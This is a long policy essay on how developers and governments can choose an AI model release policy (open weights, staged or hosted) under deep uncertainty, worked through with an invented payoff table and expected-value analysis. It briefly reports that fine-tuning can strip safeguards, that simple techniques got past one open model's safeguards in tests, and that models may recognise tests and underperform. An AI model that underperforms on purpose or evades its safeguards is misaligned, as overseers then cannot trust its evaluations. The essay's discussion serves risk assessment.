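# Choosing an AI model release policy under deep uncertainty

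## What makes a release decision hard

A release policy for an artificial intelligence (AI) model determines who may use the model and how they can access it. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, publish it for anyone to download, or start with the first and later switch to the second. Governments face the same choice indirectly when they decide what developers may publish. The choice is contentious because the most capable models can do both serious damage and a great deal of good, and informed people disagree widely about how much of each a given release would bring.

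### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until a program that combines them with a user's input produces useful output. Anyone who has the file of weights, and computers large enough to run it, can use the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes that file. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and training code. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai produced that guide together. Under hosted access, users never receive the file. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.

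The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters most after release. A developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block certain requests and replace the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work. A developer can also shut off a hosted model entirely. When a US export-control order in 2026 set a nationality rule for two of Anthropic's models, the company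 could not practically enforce it on a shared cloud service and switched both off worldwide, The Next Web reported.

People who hold the weights can also alter the model. They can delete any filter the developer added around it, and they can remove safeguards trained into the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that the best defences only make the job more laborious. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial hardware and skill to run and retrain, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. How reassuring this is remains debatable, since the chairmen of two US House committees, in a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading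 Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. A company that hosts its model first and later wishes it had published has lost some months of wider use. Publishing may still be the right choice, because those months may be valuable, and customers who meanwhile build on a competitor's model may never come back. Hosting is not perfectly reversible either, since a thief who copies the weights turns a closed model into an open one. Even so, any sensible way of deciding has to treat publishing too early and publishing too late as different kinds of mistake.

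### Marginal risk

Suppose a developer has a model that finds 65 of the 100 security flaws hidden in a set of test programs, and worries that criminals will use it to break into computers. If the best model that anyone can already download finds 60 of the flaws, releasing the new one lets criminals find five more, but if it finds only 10, they can find 55 more. Releasing the same model adds far more danger in the second case. This added danger is the release's marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

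Marginal risk is hard to assess in practice. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing it and found that the research available at the time could not establish how large it was for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

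One such assumption concerns the baseline. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, includes closed models among the existing technologies to compare an open model with. In the invented case, a hosted model that already finds 65 flaws reduces the marginal risk to nothing only if criminals can get past its safeguards. Anyone assessing one company's release therefore has to judge how well other companies protect their models.

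The baseline also changes over time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compared GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, with closed models from Anthropic. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises. This put it four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in the institute's earlier tests. A developer that waits half a year may find that its release now adds little. But small increases accumulate. If five successive releases each add five flaws to the criminals' 60, the criminals end up with 85, even though no single release looked alarming compared with the one before it.

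### From known risk to deep uncertainty

*Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014), a paper by a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, describes four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first, people admit that they might be wrong but do not measure by how much. At the second, statistics describe the uncertainty adequately, as when a forecaster gives a range with a confidence level. Insurers deal with this kind of known risk. At the third, planners can list several plausible futures but cannot assign probabilities to them. At the fourth, they know only that they do not know.

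The term "deep uncertainty" has a standard definition, which Walker takes from work by Robert Lempert and colleagues in 2003. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- the model of how the parts of the system affect one another;
- the probabilities of the key unknowns in that model;
- the value to place on the possible outcomes.

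Walker reserves the term "deep uncertainty" for the fourth level, but the definition is broader. People who agree on the list of futures and disagree only about their probabilities already meet its second condition. Disputed probabilities are then the mildest form of deep uncertainty and the one that looks most like ordinary risk, since people could always settle on a number. Disagreement about the model or about values is harder to resolve this way.

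A release decision involves three kinds of uncertainty. The first is known risk, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a fixed test. Testers can repeat the test thousands of times and report the error. The second is the chance of an event that everyone can picture but that has too few comparable cases to estimate a frequency, such as a competitor publishing an equally capable model within a year. Forecasters will give different figures for it. The third is disagreement about how the world works, such as whether wide access to a strong model helps defenders more than attackers. Wider access may improve security if defenders repair flaws faster than criminals exploit them, and may weaken it if they are slower. Adjusting one probability does not reconcile people who disagree about this.

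People also disagree about values. Someone has to weigh cheaper AI for small firms, or less power in the hands of a few companies, against a small chance of a catastrophe, and no measurement can determine how much weight each should get. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, notes that some people regard as harms what others regard as benefits. Some outcomes are not considered at all. The chapter gives the example of the World Wide Web, whose early champions expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely.

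Doing more research before deciding is sometimes the right choice. But Walker argues that studying uncertainties of this sort in advance cannot remove them, although they will shrink with time. Meanwhile, the developer has a finished model, and keeping it closed is also a decision.

### The dispute over openness in 2026

The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials considered restrictions, and on 24 July a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let firms and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on a single supplier. They also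 argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside reviewers will find faults a closed developer might miss. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls for more American open models, citing competition, local control and lower cost.

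Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its Claude models, did not sign, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI did. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever having sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, which he considers equally dangerous whether or not the weights are public. His second worry is misuse, which open weights may make worse because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model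 on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei and the signatories disagree about the balance between attack and defence. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Both sides use their view of this balance to argue for policy, and neither has the evidence to settle it, though Amodei at least proposes to settle it by testing. Both also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and closed developers stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms from competitors (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*,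 2026).

The dispute in Washington is largely about whose open-weight models people use. The House Homeland Security Committee report of 20 November compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen argue that models are harder to remove than network equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They want Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, but they also want an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

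*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes a similar recommendation on safety grounds. Hedlin argues that if American developers stop releasing open-weight models, the rest of the world will download Chinese ones, and the United States will lose its best means of spreading safeguards that are hard to remove. The argument depends on such safeguards being possible, which is still an open research problem. As of October, the US government had imposed no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In early December, a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

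Developers are releasing open-weight models while the debate continues. Mistral Large 4, from France, and the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are all available as open weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported a planned two-week delay to GLM-5.3 for safety work. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo, saying that customers wanted to run and customise models themselves. Amazon's comparison of models also shows that the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 75.2 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2, but 35.7 against 70.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work. An assessor who used the coding result as the baseline for a danger that depends on scientific skill would badly misjudge the marginal risk.

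### What NTIA could not conclude

NTIA had met the same difficulty two years earlier, when it reviewed open weights for the White House. It could not say whether open models overall bring more marginal risk than benefit. It also left narrower questions open, such as how far open weights lower the barrier to making and using chemical or biological weapons, and whether they strengthen cyberattacks more than research on defence. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring for risks and leaving the weights of then-current models unrestricted.

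The models were changing too fast for extrapolation. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that even with a perfect forecast of model performance, it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from what people do with a model and how others respond. Measurement has since improved, as the British tests show, but Amodei and the signatories still disagreed in 2026 about the balance between attack and defence, which NTIA had left open in 2024.

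NTIA described this condition as "deep uncertainty" and cited the planning literature on it in its notes. The citations cover work by Walker and colleagues on adaptive policies; robust decision making, a RAND Corporation method that tests candidate policies in many simulated futures; and the adaptive pathways of Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, which set out in advance how a plan should change as conditions do. The chapter lists these methods but doesn't apply any of them to a release.

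A developer or government could instead use its best guesses at the probabilities, even if they are contested, and choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average outcome with each possibility weighted by its probability. Given how the planners' methods have performed in practice, would they lead to better decisions about releasing a powerful model than this calculation would?

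## Setting out the options, uncertainties and goals

Expected value and the planners' methods both start with a list of the developer's options, a list of ways the world could turn out, and a way of scoring the results. How these are chosen can determine the answer before any calculation, though this step is easy to rush because it involves little mathematics.

### The XLRM frame

Robust decision making (RDM) begins by sorting what people say about a decision into four categories, which planners abbreviate to XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that affect the results but are outside the decision-maker's control. L stands for policy levers, the available actions. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually expressed as a computer model. M stands for the measures people use to judge those results. Lempert, Popper and Bankes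 set out an early version of this framework in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study of how the world could keep growing richer this century without ruining its environment.

Sorting the claims this way helps because ordinary arguments combine them. For example, the argument "someone else will publish an equally good model soon, so we may as well publish ours" contains a forecast about a competitor (X), a belief that a second dangerous model adds little to the harm done by the first (R), and a view about which harms and benefits count (M). A critic might accept the forecast but reject the other two.

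What belongs under each heading depends on who is deciding. A competitor's plans are an uncertainty for a developer, but a government that can require safety tests of every developer has some control over them. For a developer, the frame might look like this:

| Part | In a release decision |
|---|---|
| Uncertain factors (X) | Misuse the release adds; durability of safeguards; gains to defenders and researchers; concentration of power if models stay closed; whether a competitor soon publishes an equivalent |
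| Options (L) | Hosted access; vetted access; staged release; immediate open weights |
| Relationships (R) | How fast attackers and defenders adopt the model; how fast defenders repair flaws; how competitors respond |
| Measures (M) | Deaths and financial losses from misuse; flaws repaired; research and business made possible; how widely control over AI is spread |

The relationships are the hardest part to fill in. For hacking, a crude model compares how fast defenders repair flaws with how fast attackers exploit them. People who disagree about which side is faster can use the same model with different inputs, but someone who thinks attackers will mostly write fraudulent messages needs a different model. The RAND team chose a simple model with 43 inputs because the more detailed ones they surveyed could not produce a wide enough range of futures. They argued that adding detail would not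 make the century predictable.

### The range of release options

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from models a company keeps for internal use, through hosted access and conditional releases, to weights that anyone can download. Public argument tends to reduce these to open and closed. The important step is making the weights public, because the developer cannot undo it. Developers can also release more than the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with a good part of their training data.

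Vetted access gives a model only to chosen users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

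Staged release starts from a similar position but leaves open the possibility of publishing the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered version in which a developer opens a model only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Z.ai took a step in this direction by delaying GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. Such a delay counts as staged release here only if a bad finding during it would stop publication; otherwise it is a delayed open release.

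Another possible middle course is to publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but this adds little protection against people who ignore licences. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

### How much misuse a release adds

The best evidence concerns hacking, and much of it comes from GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders can use the model too.

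According to Blanco, Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, which came from testing what attackers could do rather than counting the attacks people had detected. A month is a short time for a victim to discover an intrusion and for investigators to trace it to a model running on the attacker's own computers. Still, the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to the model is some evidence against forecasts of immediate disaster, and it will become stronger evidence if it continues.

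Monitoring may be the largest difference between hosted and open-weight access. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who used hosted models risked exposing their methods and targets, and that this risk helped deter them until a good enough open-weight model removed it. Some people still misused hosted models, as Anthropic (2026) described in a September threat report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also tried to assess how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of this activity. Hosted access therefore still allows some harm, though less than open weights if Saxe is right.

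By Saxe's argument, if GLM-5.2 had already freed attackers from monitoring, GLM-5.3 gave them only extra skill. How much extra skill depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test, but trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai improved the model's coding and agentic work purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Others with enough money and skill could presumably have done something similar with the public weights, so the harm from publishing a model includes some of what people later build from it.

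Evidence on biological weapons is much weaker than evidence on hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that success in hacking rises fairly regularly with a model's general capability, while the help a model gives in biology is ambiguous and varies from one stage of the work to the next. Biology has no single test equivalent to the simulated network used for hacking. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and underperform, which would make a low score falsely reassuring.

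OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang recounts that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but went ahead. The marginal risk looks small when gpt-oss is compared with the open models already available, but someone worried about the near-expert score will conclude that none of these open models should have been published.

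More testing may not resolve these people's disagreement. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have. Even a careful capability score therefore seldom estimates marginal risk.

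### How long safeguards last

There is less disagreement here. Casper and colleagues expect that someone who sets out to remove any safeguard can do so with enough fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need to remove it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison. The result is also better evidence about one developer's safeguards than about open weights in general, since a developer could train stronger refusals into a model before publishing it.

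Safeguards can also fail by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model could make it less safe without knowing.

Whether a temporary obstacle is worth much is still disputed. A safeguard that takes a skilled team several weeks to remove may stop most petty criminals but hardly inconvenience an intelligence service. Its value therefore depends on which attackers one fears, and Zhang's main complaint about current evaluations is that they seldom specify this.

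### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Most people agree that open weights make AI cheaper and easier to adapt, but the size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on comparisons. One study projects that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output worldwide in the long run, and another estimates that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before. These figures make a large benefit plausible, but they don't measure it. The relevant benefit is only the part that requires the weights, and many of the projects might have managed equally well with hosted access.

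The same question arises for defence. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing show that defenders can gain a great deal from a powerful model without its being published. But Anthropic chose those defenders, and a small hospital's IT department or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never be chosen. Open weights would give them access without anyone's permission, but would give attackers access at the same time. Zhang notes that attackers need to find only one way in while defenders must guard every one, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. The polling measured opinion about a fast-moving field, and the long-term balance remains uncertain.

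### Concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights care more about preventing a mass concentration of power than about productivity. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In October 2026 the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed. If a few companies control the systems that do much of the world's intellectual work, they decide who may use those systems, at what price and for what purposes.

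Nobody has a good measure of this danger, because market shares and leaderboards describe the present, while the fear concerns a future in which AI matters far more. It is also unclear how much open weights would help. They let many people run a model, but training the next one still takes enormous computing power, which few organizations have. People also mean different things by concentration. An American regulator may worry about three companies in California, while an American general may worry about China. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say China's embrace of open weights is helping to close its capability gap with the United States. The same release could therefore spread power among companies and also shift it between countries.

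Analysts tend to leave this uncertainty out because it has no test score. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a value of zero, which hardly anyone in the debate believes is right.

### Keeping the measures apart

Adding up the measures too early hides information. Suppose two releases each have a net value of 100 points. The first brings 125 points of benefit and 25 of harm, and the second brings 400 of benefit and 300 of harm. A person who counts harm one and a half times as heavily would score the first at 87.5 and the second at −50. The second result depends far more on a value judgement, but an analyst who saw only the two totals of 100 would not know this.

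The RAND study kept four measures separate. One covered income and lifespan in rich countries only, another covered them worldwide, and the other two added the state of the environment to each. The first policy that looked promising did badly in many futures on the measures that included the environment or poorer countries. Measuring only the prosperity of rich countries could easily have hidden this. Later water studies tracked more measures. Slides by Robert Lempert (2016) describe one study with 26, from water supply to recreation.

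Averaging within a single measure can mislead as well. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, looked for the best way to run four reservoirs upstream of Hanoi, where full reservoirs generate more electricity and emptier ones leave room to catch floods. They wrote the goals in four ways. One was meant to be especially cautious, with a penalty that rose very steeply as the river did, but it averaged flood damage over twenty years. Dry years lowered the average enough to hide the terrible ones, and several of the resulting plans would have let a once-in-a-century flood over the dikes. Another version, which measured high water in the worst 1% of years, led to plans that held that flood back but generated less electricity. A developer who reports average annual losses from misuse could make the same mistake, since frequent small frauds and a rare catastrophe can have the same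 average.

### An invented example

The rest of the analysis uses the table below, which is small enough to work through by hand. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real model. They are points of net social value, meaning all benefits minus all harms to everyone affected. Zero is the value if the developer keeps the model entirely to itself.

| Future | Open now | Staged | Hosted only |
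|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small harm | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| An equivalent model is opened soon anyway | 20 | 15 | −10 |
| Severe harm | −1000 | −60 | −20 |

In the small-harm future, misuse adds little harm and the benefits outweigh it. Immediate open weights score 100 because everyone can use and adapt the model from the first day. Staged release scores 80 because it delays access, and never publishing the weights scores 40. A closed developer would say that 40 is too low, since most customers want answers and have no use for the weights. Seger might say that it is too high, because it leaves out the power the company accumulates. There is too little evidence on benefits to refute either view.

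In the second future, a competitor publishes an equally capable model within months, whatever this developer does. Most of the benefits and harms arrive anyway, so all three numbers are small. Opening now scores 20 because it brings the benefits forward. Hosted access scores −10 because the company pays to run and police a service, and customers become tied to it, even though a free equivalent is available. Defenders could object to the 20 because, if the model is dangerous, publishing it first also brings the attacks forward and takes away the months in which a programme like Glasswing could have repaired flaws.

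In the severe-harm future, the public weights enable large-scale damage that would not otherwise have happened. The −1000 is the most disputed number in the table. Someone reassured by the lack of serious attacks tied to GLM-5.3 would choose a smaller loss, while someone worried about an engineered pandemic would choose a much larger one. The −20 for hosted access covers some misuse before the developer blocks it, but not theft of the weights.

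The −60 for staging deserves the most suspicion, and much of the case for staging depends on it. The figure is correct only if the trial period reveals the danger and the developer then refuses to publish, so that society suffers only from misuse during the trial and the cost of running it. If the tests miss the danger, or the developer publishes on schedule anyway, the correct figure is close to −1000.

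### Who chooses the rows and columns

Deleting a row from the table, and with it a possible future, can decide which policy looks best. Without the severe-harm future, opening now is best in every remaining future, whatever their probabilities. If severe harm is the only future considered, hosted access is best. Deleting a column, which removes an option, can matter as much, though the effect is less obvious. If nobody proposes staging, the developer has to choose between a possible loss of 1000 and giving up most of the benefits, and the discussion becomes the familiar debate between open and closed release.

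The example is biased toward hosted access because none of its three futures has closed models letting a company or a government entrench itself. Hosted access therefore never does worse than −20 and looks like the safe choice. A supporter of open weights could reasonably add that future, with a large loss in the last column. Someone could also split severe harm into a biological future and a cyber future, which would double its weight in any method that counts the futures in which an option does well.

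*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the general point that this planning stage determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the analyst consults and how much risk counts as acceptable. The people who draw up the table therefore have a good deal of power over its result, and they may not notice they are using it.

The best guard is to let opponents add to the table before anyone calculates. Each side should be able to propose options, futures and measures, and to enter its own scores where it rejects someone else's. Under RAND's approach, the table should ideally include every plausible future in which at least one option fails by somebody's values. The options should be wide-ranging too. The RAND team began with only one kind of policy, a fixed effort to cut pollution per unit of output, and found that no level of effort performed acceptably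 in all the futures they had come to consider important. They then devised policies with near-term targets that later governments could relax, and some of these did better than any fixed policy. But the team had RAND colleagues stand in for the interested parties, and colleagues are a poor substitute for people who actually disagree.

In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) used a simple model of a lake and the people around it to find a solution for each of three worldviews, then evaluated each solution under the assumptions of the other two. In the release example, an optimist, who expects little harm, would open the weights, which scores 100 if the optimist is right but −1000 in the future a pessimist expects. The pessimist would choose hosted access, which scores −20 if the pessimist is right and 40 if the optimist is. Both can see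 how badly their choice might turn out without giving up their beliefs. Drawing on a joint design process in Italy, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, values the method because people can stay loyal to their own community while they work towards a compromise, and suggests that this may even be a precondition for one.

If everyone can contribute, a participant can invent a future so terrible for the other side's option that it outweighs everything else. The RAND team accepted only inputs that let their model reproduce past trends and a range of published forecasts. A release analysis could apply a similar test. Anyone who proposes a future in which attackers exploit new weights within days should explain why the month after GLM-5.3 was so quiet, and anyone who proposes one in which hosted access prevents nearly all misuse should explain the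 cases in Anthropic's threat report. If the explanation is reasonable, the future should stay in the analysis, even if the company paying for it objects.

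## Deciding by expected value

Expected value is the usual way to choose between options with uncertain results. For an option *a* and a list of futures *s*, the formula is:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the probability of future *s*, V(*a*, *s*) is the score of option *a* in that future, and Σ means summing the products over all futures. The probabilities must sum to one, and the option with the highest total is best.

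The method considers both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, so an unlikely danger counts but doesn't automatically override everything else. It also allows special caution about catastrophes. A government that considers one loss of 1,000 points worse than a thousand separate losses of one point can count the single loss as more than 1,000 points. The calculation is a sensible starting point for a developer, though philosophers dispute whether a rational person must decide this way.

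### The example in numbers

In the invented example, *p* is the probability of severe harm, and the remaining probability is split equally between the small-harm future and the one in which a competitor opens an equivalent model. Opening now scores 100 in the first of those two futures and 20 in the second, an average of 60, and it scores −1000 if harm is severe. Its expected value is therefore 60(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 60 − 1060*p*. The same calculation gives 47.5 − 107.5*p* for staged release and 15 − 35*p* for hosted access.

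| Probability of severe harm | Open now | Staged | Hosted only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 58.9 | 47.4 | 15.0 |
| 1% | 49.4 | 46.4 | 14.7 |
| 2% | 38.8 | 45.4 | 14.3 |
| 10% | −46.0 | 36.8 | 11.5 |
| 50% | −470.0 | −6.3 | −2.5 |

Opening now is best if *p* is below about 1.3%, staging is best between 1.3% and about 45%, and hosted access is best above that.

The size of a disagreement about *p* is therefore a poor guide to whether it affects the decision. Two advisers who put *p* at 3% and 30% should both recommend staging. But if they put it at 1% and 2%, which is near agreement by the standards of this subject, they should recommend different policies.

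### Break-even and sensitivity analysis

Break-even analysis finds the probability at which two options have the same expected value. Compared with opening now, staging scores an average of 12.5 points lower if harm is not severe and 940 points higher if it is. If *p* is the probability of severe harm, the options tie when 12.5(1 − *p*) = 940*p*, which gives the 1.3% above. The developer then needs only enough evidence to judge whether *p* is likely to be higher or lower than that.

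RAND researchers explored this kind of reasoning in an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1% risk of AI catastrophe would justify action on a large economic scale, because life is so valuable. But a small probability doesn't justify every precaution. In the example, hosted access gives up 45 points on average when harm is not severe, so it beats opening now only if *p* is above 4.4%.

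Sensitivity analysis changes the other inputs one at a time to see whether the answer stays the same. The next table shows how far each change moves the threshold between opening now and staging.

| Changed assumption | Opening now beats staging if *p* is below |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.3% |
| Severe harm after opening now costs 300 points | 5.0% |
| Severe harm after opening now costs 10,000 points | 0.13% |
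| An equivalent model is nine times as likely as the small-harm future | 0.7% |
| The trial fails to prevent severe harm half the time | 2.6% |

The size of the severe loss matters most and is also the most disputed number in the example. A likely competitor lowers the threshold, because opening now gains little if everyone will soon have an equivalent model anyway. Developers often cite competitors as a reason to publish, and competition would still favour opening if it also made *p* smaller by reducing the release's marginal risk, so an analyst has to adjust *p* and the threshold together.

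If the trial fails half the time, as in the last row, opening now is the better choice at *p* = 2%.

### What better evidence is worth

A developer can also use expected value to estimate the most that research could be worth. Suppose *p* is 2% and the developer could learn with certainty which future will occur. It would open now in the small-harm future (scoring 100) and the equivalent-model future (20), and choose hosted access in the severe-harm future (−20). With probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, the average score is 58.4. Without this information, the best option is staging, which averages about 45.4. Perfect information is therefore worth about 13 points, and no study of which future will occur can be worth more.

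All 13 points come from learning whether harm will be severe. Learning what the competitor plans is worth nothing by itself, because the developer would open now in either of the milder futures.

Real tests are fallible. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm would be worth about 9 points if the developer could run it before deciding. One that catches only 30% would be worth about a quarter of a point. After a clean result from the weaker test, *p* would still be 1.4%, so the developer would stage the release just as it would have without testing. Because the clean result would not change the decision, it would have no value for that decision.

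### The value of waiting

An expected value calculation can account for what an AI developer might learn later. People sometimes object that it treats a choice as final, but that is true only of a careless calculation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) showed that an analyst who ignores future learning will overrate an irreversible project such as developing a wilderness. Developing the land gives up the chance to act on later information, and the calculation should count that loss even if the land's developer is not averse to risk. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to business. A firm that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option. Investing uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as its ordinary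 cost.

In the example, suppose *p* is 2% and the developer stages the release but commits to publishing on schedule regardless of the trial's results. Severe harm then subtracts about 1,000 points, and the plan is worth 26.55 points. If the developer can still refuse to publish, the plan is worth 45.35 points, so the option to refuse is worth 18.8. Delay reduces the benefits by 12.25 points, so staging with this option is worth 6.55 points more than opening now.

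Waiting has this value only if somebody uses the time. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* argues that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy stays the same, so measures that make the capabilities harder to acquire help only for a limited period. It recommends using that period to build safeguards at later steps between the model and harm. For a release, this could mean repairing the flaws a model finds before anyone can download the model. A six-month delay in which nobody tests the model or repairs anything mostly postpones the benefits.

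A company's own calculation may also differ from society's. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can make cheap, reversible updates or costly, less reversible ones, and that waits until conditions justify each. The firm maximises its own value, so it counts harm to others only if that harm affects the firm. It also controls how often it publishes test results, and the model predicts that it will stop publishing them just before a major release. If real developers behave like this, outsiders' evidence will be most out of date when they most need it.

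### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need a value for *p*. No record of past AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate one, so analysts ask people.

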